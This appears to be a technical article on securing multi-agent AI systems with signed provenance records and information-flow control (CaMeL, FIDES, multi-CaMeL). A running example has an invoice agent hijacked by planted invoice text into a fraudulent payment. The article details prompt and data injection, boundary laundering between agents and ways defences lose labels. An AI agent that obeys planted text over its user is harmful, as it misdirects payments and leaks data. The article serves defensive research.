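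Investigators had to use other evidence to find out how the attacker got in. GitHub's activity records showed that the bot account had pushed the commits. Around the same time, eight users had flooded the project with 36 junk proposals to add a donation page. The number missing from the sequence, 2155, belonged to a proposal that had exploited a badly configured workflow. Datadog concluded that the attacker had used it to steal the bot's credentials. Microsoft is more cautious, noting that the public records show the workflow ran before the bot's pushes but not how the attacker obtained the credentials.

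A signed record of Dana's payment would likewise lead an investigator back to the invoice agent's request, but not to the attacker's sentence.

The records are useful only if someone looks at them. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of its compromise from outside researchers, not from its own alerts. Yet both workflow runs that published malicious packages had failed, which was an obvious warning sign. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. In the MCP case, the main vulnerability databases still had no public warning when CloudSEK published its report eleven days after the attack.

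Provenance also helps a project recall bad packages, because it ties each one to a commit and the project can then look for everything else built from that commit. Users can replace a bad package with a clean version, although they may also need to change any stolen passwords. Dana may have no way to recover €4,000 once the transfer has gone through, so tracing it afterwards helps her less.

Provenance works better against substitution. Someone who publishes an impostor package can't obtain provenance from the real project's repository without first breaking into it, so a user who requires provenance from that repository will reject the impostor. Similarly, a signature check on an A2A agent card catches a copy with a changed address.

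### When the maintainer is the attacker

An attacker compromised xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, by becoming one of its maintainers rather than by breaking in. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021 and gradually won a share of control from the project's overworked maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could give an attacker control of some Linux machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it a month later while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual.

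Jia Tan was authorized to sign the release. Much of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. A rule that releases must be built directly from the repository would have exposed the extra script. Jia Tan could still have added the script to the repository, but with a greater risk that someone would notice it.

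The latest version of SLSA has a Source Track, which records how each change entered the repository, including who was involved and whether it passed the required reviews. A user could demand this record and reject commits that bypassed review, like the ones at Red Hat. But the project's owner chooses the review process and, in SLSA's definition, also determines "the intent of the software". If the attacker has that authority, as Jia Tan did, the record can be complete and correct even though the change is malicious.

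Code review can catch malicious code because a second person reads the change and may object. A signature on the review only shows that it took place. The same is true of a second agent's signed approval of Dana's payment.

### Repeating the step

A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce exactly the same files. Outsiders can then check it without trusting the server that ran it, by building the program on their own machines and comparing the results. If Orion's build had been reproducible, comparing it with a clean build could have exposed the swapped file. The TanStack cache would not have affected an independent builder that didn't use it.

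Cox explains that the technique works even against Thompson's attack. To test a suspect compiler, A, you compile its source with an unrelated compiler, B, to get a new compiler, C. You then compile A's source again, once with A and once with C. If A's program file matches its source, A and C should behave identically, so the two results should match bit for bit. A back door in A's program file that isn't in its source would make the results differ, unless B contained a matching one.

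Many ordinary builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as the finished file containing the time, a folder name or the user's name. Engineers can remove such differences one by one, but a language model's output is harder to repeat. A model usually chooses each token partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, a busy server may process the same request in a different batch, which can change the order in which it adds decimal numbers and so slightly change the results. Specialised software can prevent this but usually runs more slowly. An outsider would also need the model itself, and the companies behind most of the leading models don't release them.

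Even reproducing the agent's output exactly wouldn't protect Dana. If an outsider gave the same model the same poisoned invoice, the model would probably request the same fraudulent payment, and the match would prove only that nobody had altered the agent's output. Similarly, rebuilding AsyncAPI's packages from the malicious commits would have reproduced the malware.

A different model might resist the planted text, just as an unrelated compiler is unlikely to have the same back door. A program could compare only the amounts and account numbers in the two models' outputs, so the wording wouldn't have to match. The outputs would probably differ on the €4,000, but if the attacker kept to €400, both models could copy the planted account number and produce matching results.

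### A plan written in advance

An in-toto layout lists every step and every permitted key before the work begins. This suits software, because a project builds each release in much the same way. But an agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs a translator or a tax specialist, and choose one nobody had considered. The owner could allow any agent to take any step, but then the layout would no longer catch an unauthorized step. Requiring a new signed layout for each change would keep the check, but someone would have to decide whether the change served the user's purpose.

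Paying invoices is routine enough for a fixed plan. Dana's company could write a layout that only allows the job to pass from the coordinator to the invoice agent and then to the payment agent. It could also adapt in-toto's rule for matching files, so that the account number in the payment request must match one in the company's supplier register. The attacker's number would then fail the check even though the invoice agent had signed the request. For a new supplier, someone would have to add an account number to the register, and if they copied it from the invoice being paid, a fraudulent number would pass the check.

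## Signing what each agent received and produced

A delegation record for Dana's payment names the agents that took part but leaves out the messages they exchanged. For software, in-toto records digests of the files that enter and leave each step. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose computing digests of messages in the same way at every step of an agent's work.

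Krishnan and colleagues published this individual Internet-Draft on 18 March 2026, and it expired on 19 September. It is a companion to the actor-chain draft, which covers who delegated to whom. Despite its name, the intent chain records content, and its only record of Dana's intention is a hash of the sentence she typed.

### An entry for every step

Agents and filters both write entries in the chain. A filter is a program that checks or rewrites a message on its way from one agent to the next. Some filters use a model, for example to look for prompt injection, while others apply fixed rules, such as a limit on amounts. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

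```
{
  "type": "non_deterministic",
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/invoice-agent",
  "input_hash": "sha256:7d1e...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:c94b...",
  "iat": 1796469000,
  "intent_digest": "sha256:e02a...",
  "intent_sig": "eyJhbGci..."
}
```

A model has the type "non-deterministic" because it may not produce the same output twice. A rule-based filter has the type "deterministic", and its entry includes a hash of the rule, so an investigator can apply the rule again and compare the results. The `iat` field gives the time. The software arranges the other fields in a standard format, hashes them to produce `intent_digest`, and signs that digest with the agent's private key.

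The output hash of each entry must equal the input hash of the next. If Dana's company has a filter that enforces a €5,000 limit, her job produces four entries:

| Entry | Signed by | Input hash covers | Output hash covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coordinator | Dana's request to pay the €400 invoice | The task for the invoice agent |
| 1 | Invoice agent | The task for the invoice agent | A request to pay €4,000 to the attacker's account |
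| 2 | Limit filter | The request to pay €4,000 | The same request, unchanged |
| 3 | Payment agent | The same request | The transfer order |

Every signature is valid and every pair of hashes matches, but the log doesn't include the attacker's document. Each entry has only one input hash, which has to match the previous output hash, so the invoice agent can't add the document to its input without causing a mismatch. The company could log the program that fetched the document as a separate step, but then the invoice agent's input hash would cover the document instead of the task.

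*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a better format for this purpose, which records the source and a hash of each piece of text an agent observes, along with the tool call that brought it in. The log would then show that the invoice agent had received both the task and the document, but not which of them led to the €4,000 request, because a hash identifies a text without measuring its influence.

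### One hash for the whole list

The entries go into a registry, a log that programs can add to but not delete from. Krishnan and colleagues expect some chains to have 20 to 50 entries or more, too many to send with every request. The token therefore contains only the registry's address and a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to the whole list. The software computes the root by combining hashes in pairs, as in Sigstore's public log.

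When the invoice agent needs a token for calling the payment agent, entries 0 to 2 already exist. If *d*₀, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their digests and H is the hash function, the root is

*r* = H(H(*d*₀, *d*₁), *d*₂)

The third digest has no partner in the first round, so it moves up unchanged. The authorization server puts the root *r* in the token and signs the token. If someone later rewrote entry 1, *d*₁ would change and the recomputed root would no longer match the one in the token.

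Each new token contains a new root that covers everything logged so far. In this example, the payment agent's own entry, entry 3, comes after the server has issued the token. If the bank accepts an ordinary transfer order and nobody requests another token, no signed root will ever cover that entry.

### Before the payment and after it

When the request arrives, the payment agent checks the server's signature on the token and confirms that a root and a registry address are present. It can also query the registry for the types of entries in the chain, to enforce a rule such as "a filter must follow every agent's output". This rule establishes only that a filter ran, so the chain would still satisfy it if a guardrail model examined a planted instruction and let it through.

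Krishnan and colleagues consider a full check unnecessary for most requests. The content already exists by then, the receiving service usually doesn't have the earlier messages, and verifying dozens of signatures takes time. For deletions, transfers and administrative actions, however, they recommend the full check that an investigator would make after an incident:

1. Take the root from a saved copy of the token and fetch the entries from the registry.
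2. Recompute the root and compare the two.
3. Verify the signature on every entry.
4. Compare each output hash with the next input hash.
5. Apply the rule-based filters again to the original content and compare the results.

Dana's transfer would pass, because nobody tampered with the chain. To find the problem, an investigator would have to read the messages, which the registry doesn't hold. If the company kept copies, the hashes would prove that they matched the originals. The investigator could then locate the faulty hop by seeing €400 in the invoice agent's task and €4,000 in its request. If the attacker had asked for €400, the investigator would see a task without an account number and a request with one, just as in an honest payment.

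If the invoice agent's output hash differs from the filter's input hash, either program may have recorded a false hash, or someone may have changed the message between them. The mismatch narrows the fault to that link but doesn't show which of these happened, although Krishnan and colleagues treat it as locating the fault.

Another of their checks fails on their own sample data. They propose that investigators confirm that every agent or model-based filter in the log also appears in the token's list of actors, and treat any that doesn't as unregistered. Two of the four agents and filters in the sample log, a guardrail filter and an agent that runs tools, are missing from the sample token's list, so an investigator following the rule would flag both as unregistered.

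### Keeping the key away from the agent

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that records an agent writes about itself can't give outsiders non-repudiation, meaning evidence that the agent's operator can't later disown. In their individual draft, revised in September, an independent auditing service keeps the records instead. Tools and outside services also keep their own records of the requests they receive. No IETF group backs the work. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on the subject, and the IETF declined in July.

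*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) gives control of an agent's signing key to the deployer, the service that hosts the agent. The deployer's runtime, the software around the agent, hashes each output and signs a record containing the hash, the agent's identity, an expiry time and a reference to the record of the agent that delegated the work. The agent has no access to the key and doesn't fill in any of the fields. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a kernel similarly holds the key and signs on the agent's behalf.

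With this arrangement, a hijacked agent can't send one message and sign a record of another. As Liu and Yu acknowledge, the runtime will still sign a hash of any harmful message the agent sends. They also have to trust the runtime, since an intruder who controlled it could sign anything.

### A stolen key and a false parent

Liu and Yu compare three ways to link the records of a parent agent, which delegates a job, and a child agent, which receives it. In a signed linked list, the child's deployer includes a hash of the parent's record and signs the result. In the Merkle version, the child's deployer signs a root covering all earlier records. In a co-signed graph, the parent's and child's deployers both sign the link.

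Suppose an outside firm hosts the invoice agent, and a thief steals that firm's key. The thief writes a payment request and a record naming Dana's coordinator as the parent. Anyone who has seen the coordinator's record can compute its hash, so the claim passes verification under the first two designs. It fails under the co-signed graph because the coordinator's deployer never signed the link.

| Design | Who signs the link | False parent claim made with the child's stolen key | Mean time to check links at a depth of five |
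|---|---|---|---|
| Signed linked list | Child's deployer | Accepted | 0.024 ms |
| Merkle version | Child's deployer | Accepted | 0.073 ms |
| Co-signed graph | Both deployers | Rejected | 0.499 ms |

While the keys were safe, all three designs rejected every altered chain in 27,000 trials. The alterations included removing, inserting and transplanting records. Liu and Yu present this as a test of their code against a fixed list of alterations, not as a measure of security.

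Co-signing requires the parent's deployer to be online, and the delegation fails if that deployer refuses or doesn't answer. It doesn't protect against a thief who has both keys. It also adds nothing when one deployer hosts both agents, as would happen if Dana's company hosted all of her agents, because links inside a deployer need only that deployer's signature.

The link covers a hash of the child's output, so the parent's deployer signs after the child has produced that output. The deployer could therefore inspect the €4,000 request before signing. But Liu and Yu use the deployer's signature only to show that it authorized the delegation, and don't require the deployer to judge the content.

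### What the records cost

Liu and Yu also ran a live workflow on a laptop. A parent found a child agent through its A2A agent card and sent it a task, and the child called an MCP tool before a local language model wrote the answer. They ran 30 tasks in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Mean time for the whole task | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes |
| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
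| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

Every legitimate task with records passed verification. In a separate staged attack that used only the child's key, the linked list accepted the false parent and the co-signed graph rejected it. The linked list took longer than the co-signed graph even though it does less work, so the timing differences are probably due largely to chance. For the co-signed graph, the child took 11.6 ms to issue a record and the verifier took 16.7 ms to check it, compared with 681 ms for the model to write its answer.

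The three services shared one computer, so the test did not include public network delays. In another test, on Amazon servers in three zones, issuing a record took 3.7 ms on average and checking it 5.0 ms. That test did not include encrypted connections or the model.

Logs take little storage for a single job but add up across many jobs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of 512 bytes and about 0.048 ms per event for a hash-chained log. At that size, a job with a thousand events would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such jobs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting the messages themselves.

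### Disputes between companies

These records are most useful when the parties blame one another. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three to pursue for a refund.

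Krishnan and colleagues describe an operator that denies its agent produced a harmful instruction and blames a filter further down the chain. The agent's signed output hash would refute the denial if someone still had the text. If the filter did change the text, the filter's entry would contain different hashes for input and output.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), notes that a signed action record doesn't prove the action happened, only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy. InterSAGE's designers are less careful, concluding from a valid signature that the named agent performed the recorded action unless someone had compromised the kernel. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out that a service provider also can't establish what the user intended from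 a runtime's signature.

Delivery needs separate evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, accept that a message arrived only if the receiver signed a receipt, because an entry in the sender's log isn't enough. Their prototype packs the evidence for each message into a bundle that a reviewer can check years later without access to either company's systems. The companies have to keep their old public keys and records of which keys they revoked and when. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether a signature came from the key's rightful owner or from someone who stole the key.

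### Lost registries and guessable hashes

If the registry disappears, the root in a saved token still proves that a particular list existed, but nobody can recover the list from it. If the tokens are lost, an investigator has no signed root to compare with the registry's entries, because the registry doesn't store the tokens. Krishnan and colleagues recommend keeping copies of both in separate places. They also recommend that a service that can't reach the registry reject high-risk requests and let low-risk ones through with a note in the log.

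*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) presents a method for tracing authorship when all such records are lost. It hides a signal in the model's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right keys can recover which agent wrote which part of a text. Heavy rewriting degrades the signal, and the method is not designed to resist forgery.

Hashes can also reveal short values, which are easy to guess, though nobody can work backwards from a hash to a long, unpredictable message. If a company hashed only the amount of Dana's payment, someone with access to the registry could hash every amount up to €10,000 in cents and look for a match. An ordinary computer could make those million attempts almost instantly. Krishnan and colleagues suggest adding a salt, a random string, to short content before hashing it. The next agent and any investigator would need the same salt to produce a matching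 input hash, so the salt would also have to be kept safe.

### Tracing a compromise to its source

Once the records point to the invoice agent, the company can revoke the agent's credentials. That stops further payments for the moment, but a new copy of the agent would read the same document and might make the same request, so the company also has to find the planted text.

Investigators can easily stop before they trace a harmful action to its source. Suppose agent A follows planted text and misleads B, whose request makes C do something harmful. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an investigator who starts from C's action will probably blame B. Automated analysis is still unreliable. *BLADE* (2026), a tool for analysing failures in multi-agent systems, identified the responsible agent 66.8% of the time and the exact step 57.6% of the time.

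Ordinary logs often lack the detail needed to trace an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a false report from GPT-Researcher, an agent that gathers material and writes summaries. The log pointed to a poisoned knowledge base but didn't record which function call had brought in the bad text. Analysis of the program's code left 1,518 candidates, which would take hours to check by hand. Using the paper's tool, Origin, analysts narrowed each of eight test incidents to the one correct call. If the log includes that call's inputs, the user can tell which file to delete; otherwise, the developers learn where to add logging. Origin covers only applications whose code sets the order of steps in advance, which excludes agents like OpenClaw that choose their next step as they go.

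*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's recorded reasoning to trace attacks. The tool starts with a suspicious action and uses a language model to work out which earlier result led the agent to each tool call. It marks the calls that go beyond the user's request and follows them back to an outside source. In a test on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, it found in 94% of cases the exact line where the planted text had entered.

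In another test on 100 attacks, Yao and colleagues replaced those links with the plain order of events. Accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and AgentTracer recovered 59% of the attacker's steps, down from 90%. A list of signed hashes preserves the order of events but contains none of the reasoning or tool results that AgentTracer needs.

Signed hashes could still support this kind of tracing, because AgentTracer relies on logs that the attacker hasn't altered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance systems for agents, found no established guarantee against tampering in the descriptions it reviewed. Dana's company could keep the full logs private and use the hashes to prove that nobody had changed them.

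AgentTracer would have a good chance of tracing the €4,000 transfer, since the amount contradicts Dana's request. A €400 transfer to the attacker would be harder to trace. The tool compares each action and its target with what the user authorized, and Dana authorized a payment without naming an account, so the tool might classify the transfer as legitimate and not trace it back to the document that caused it.

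## Tracking untrusted text through models and across agents

Hash-linked records and tracing tools help Dana's company only after the money has gone. To stop the payment, the company's software has to trace the account number in the request to its source document before the payment agent acts. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data on arrival, keeping the label attached as agents use the data, and checking it before any important action. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, the payment agent can then check the content graph as well as the authority graph.

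### The least trusted input

An integrity label says how far the source of some data is trusted to influence actions. The idea goes back to Kenneth Biba's work on the integrity of computer systems in 1977. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one rule: a result is only as trusted as the least trusted data that went into it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the rule like this, where ℓ is a label and ⊔ picks the less trusted of two labels:

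ℓ(output) = ℓ(input₁) ⊔ ℓ(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(inputₙ)

They then allow a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all of its details are trusted. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, applies a very similar rule. Here is how it works for Dana:

| Part of the payment | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | Dana's request | Trusted |
| €400 | Dana's request | Trusted |
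| €4,000 | The attacker's text | Untrusted |
| The attacker's account number | The attacker's text | Untrusted |
| The supplier's real account number | The invoice | Untrusted |

The rule blocks the €4,000 transfer, and it would also block a €400 transfer to the attacker, which most of the other mechanisms let through. But it blocks the honest payment too, because the supplier's real account number comes from a document that a stranger wrote. The rule that David C relayed, under which an agent's privileges drop to those of anyone whose text it reads, had the same drawback. With labels, however, the company can see that a single value is causing the block.

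A label can also list everyone who could have written a piece of data. When a program combines two pieces, it merges their lists, so a value based on both Dana's request and the invoice would list both Dana and the supplier. The company could then accept account numbers only from known suppliers. But the list would have to include anyone who could have altered the document on its way to Dana, and the company may not know who they are.

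### Why models make everything untrusted

In a conventional program, an engineer can see from the code which inputs affect which outputs. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that everything it writes depends on everything it has read. Once the invoice agent has opened an invoice, all its later output is untrusted, even if it only repeats the €400 that Dana typed.

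Costa and colleagues measured how much this assumption reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and a set of attacks that plant instructions in the data. In runs without attacks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When the researchers labelled the agent's context in this way and enforced their policies, those figures fell to 37.5% and 20%.

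Researchers have looked for less drastic ways to label a model's output. One method that Costa and colleagues mention finds the messages that influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels, which estimate how much information from each source an output contains. Both approaches would let more tasks through, but an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker would have good reason to look for such errors.

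### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's that uses two models with different powers. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole job. It doesn't see any untrusted data.
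2. An interpreter runs the program. If a step requires reading a document, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy.

For Dana's request, the program might look like this:

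```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=400)
```

The attacker's instruction to send €4,000 now has no effect, because the program sets the amount. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. Only the policy check can stop that payment, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient would also reject the correct number.

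Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks off and then on. With the checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished with the checks off, and in none of the 588 that finished with them on.

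Most of the attacks behind those figures were easy for CaMeL even without the checks, which helps explain why the checks seemed to add so little protection relative to their large drawbacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a job that only summarises transactions. Separating planning from reading generally defeats these attacks on its own. Dana's job belongs with the other 47, because its program already contains a payment.

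The separation can also fail. In one task, the agent had to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't read the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained, including an attacker's.

### FIDES: hiding values and revealing a little

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses its actions one at a time instead of planning the whole job in advance. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so its context stays trusted.

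FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of a result. In one banking test, the user asked the planner to change their password if anything looked suspicious. The planner could see the dates and amounts of recent transactions but not their descriptions. It noticed an unusually large payment and changed the password.

Sometimes the planner needs information from a hidden value before it can choose the next step. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner can have a quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The answer is still untrusted, but an attacker can do much less with one bit than with a paragraph, so a policy can make an exception for it.

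The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo without this restriction on answers, which they found unnecessary for most of the tasks. They used GPT-4o and removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
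| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. Hiding variables therefore recovers some of the task completion lost to labels, though it has drawbacks.

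AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use, so the zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. Many of the failures in banking were by design, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

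### Lost labels and false data

Tracking protects an agent only if the software never loses a label, and Garby and colleagues found several ways for CaMeL to lose one. In a simplified version of their main example, which concerns secrets instead of untrusted text, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL updates a label only when it carries out a change, so if the balance is high, the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted after it was put inside a longer piece of text.

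*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with false data instead of planted instructions. An undefended GPT-5.2 agent resisted nearly all planted instructions, but about half of the false-data attacks succeeded. Separating the two models cut that share to about a quarter. CaMeL's normal tracking hardly improved on this because a bug dropped the labels from values the quarantined model extracted. Its strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

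This is a problem for Dana. Newer models are getting better at ignoring instructions in the text they read, but an account number is the kind of data the invoice agent was looking for, not an instruction.

Defences other than CaMeL also limit which tasks an agent can complete. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that tracks labels with an existing programming library and lets an agent keep using tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 41 defences can't handle tasks in which outside content has to direct the agent's actions.

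### Endorsement

To pay a new supplier, Dana's company has to act on some untrusted data. Deliberately raising the label on a piece of data is called endorsement. Garby and colleagues make it an explicit command in their programming language for agents, so an auditor can find each place where a program uses it. They also give a computer-checked proof that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

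Endorsing a value is safest when it has few possibilities. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of *n* fixed categories, and the agent endorses the category and puts it in the subject line of a reply. An attacker who controls the email can influence which category is chosen, which gives them at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, but can't put their own text in the subject line.

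*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer's screen, and lets the planner see yes-or-no answers about hidden data. The planner could still reconstruct all of the data by asking enough questions, so the researchers cap the number of steps.

An account number has far too many possible values for this approach. But if Dana's company kept a register of 64 approved suppliers, the quarantined model could choose one of them and the payment program could look up the account. The attacker would have six bits of influence, enough to send the money to the wrong supplier but not to a new account.

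If a supplier isn't on the register, the company has to decide who may endorse the number. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers studied the equivalent question for secrets. Under their principle of robust declassification, an attacker must not be able to use a deliberate release of information to learn more than the owner meant to reveal. In practice, untrusted data shouldn't control the decision to release information. Costa and colleagues note that requiring a trusted context for each consequential action achieves a form of robust declassification, since any release can then count as intentional.

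By the same reasoning, the invoice may supply the account number but shouldn't influence the decision to trust that number. If the invoice agent makes that decision after reading the invoice, the attacker's text can lead the agent to endorse the attacker's number. The decision has to come from Dana, from a company rule, or from a program written before anyone opened the invoice.

Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built, takes the last of these approaches. A model writes the program, including any endorsements, and tests it in a simulated world before it handles real data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Without endorsement, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

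Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The program had endorsed the file before reading it, as the principle requires. Without that endorsement, Randori would have blocked the attack. Garby and colleagues say information-flow control can't prevent such attacks, and report that CaMeL's designers excluded the same kind of attack from their threat model. A €400 transfer to the attacker would be another example. Dana's company can decide in advance to let the invoice set the account number, but the number may still be wrong.

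*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a document signed by an authenticated author could justify a more permissive label. If the supplier signed its invoices and the company already knew its public key, an attacker without the private key couldn't supply the account number. The company could also ask Dana to endorse the account number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that asking for approval only when a policy check fails cut the number of requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with no loss of completed tasks.

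### Losing the label between agents

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. When one agent calls another, the second agent's "user" is the first agent, and its request may contain text from anywhere. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting failure boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL:

1. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.
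2. A database agent fetched the applications, which included a planted instruction to email them to an outside address.
3. The coordinator's quarantined model summarised them, and its program put the summary into a request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent's privileged model read the whole request as trusted instructions. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

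Neither the database agent nor the coordinator deviated from its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In any system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, if agents can include tool results in their requests, some request will let the tool's output influence an agent's plan. An agent with the tool can pass the output to an agent below it. If there is none, it can return the output to its caller, which can include it in the next request.

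Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, which that model can't read. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and it preserves the record of each variable's origin as the variable moves between agents. Dana's invoice agent could tell the payment agent to pay €400 to the account in a certain variable, but couldn't write the account number into the instruction.

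The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

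All the attacks that got past the individual copies of CaMeL involved boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL was designed to prevent and did prevent in this test. However, only 0.2% of attacks on average got past the individual copies. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score without any defence doesn't mean it is immune to attackers who adapt.

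More importantly for Dana, none of these tests used security policies. The zeros mean that planted text never gave an agent a new action to carry out, but they don't show that a planted account number would be harmless. Multi-CaMeL would deliver the attacker's number to the payment agent still labeled with its origin, and the payment agent would need a policy that used that information.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller with the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some failures came from planning too early. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates would return data for other dates, and the program that had called it would continue without detecting the mismatch.

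Multi-CaMeL covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single agent above it. Agents that talk as equals or share a message queue have no obvious place to separate instructions from data.

### Who writes the label

If agents label their own messages, a hijacked agent can label the attacker's account number as trusted. It can also paraphrase the document and present the result as its own work. Signing the label doesn't help, because the receiver still relies on the agent to quote its sources faithfully.

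Alternatively, the runtime can assign the labels. It tracks which documents an agent opens. Once an agent opens an untrusted one, the runtime can mark all of the agent's later messages as untrusted, regardless of content, so a paraphrase gets the same label as the original. *SafeFlow* (2026) works this way, copying labels from one agent to the next and to anything an agent retrieves. A model can't remove a label by explaining why the text looks safe.

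*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to a second agent through a channel that the runtime controlled. The runtime passed along the label marking the instruction as untrusted and blocked the second agent's critical action. The label would have been lost if the first agent had paraphrased the instruction over a channel outside the runtime's control. According to the paper, authenticating a message cryptographically cannot make up for a failure to record what the message depended on.

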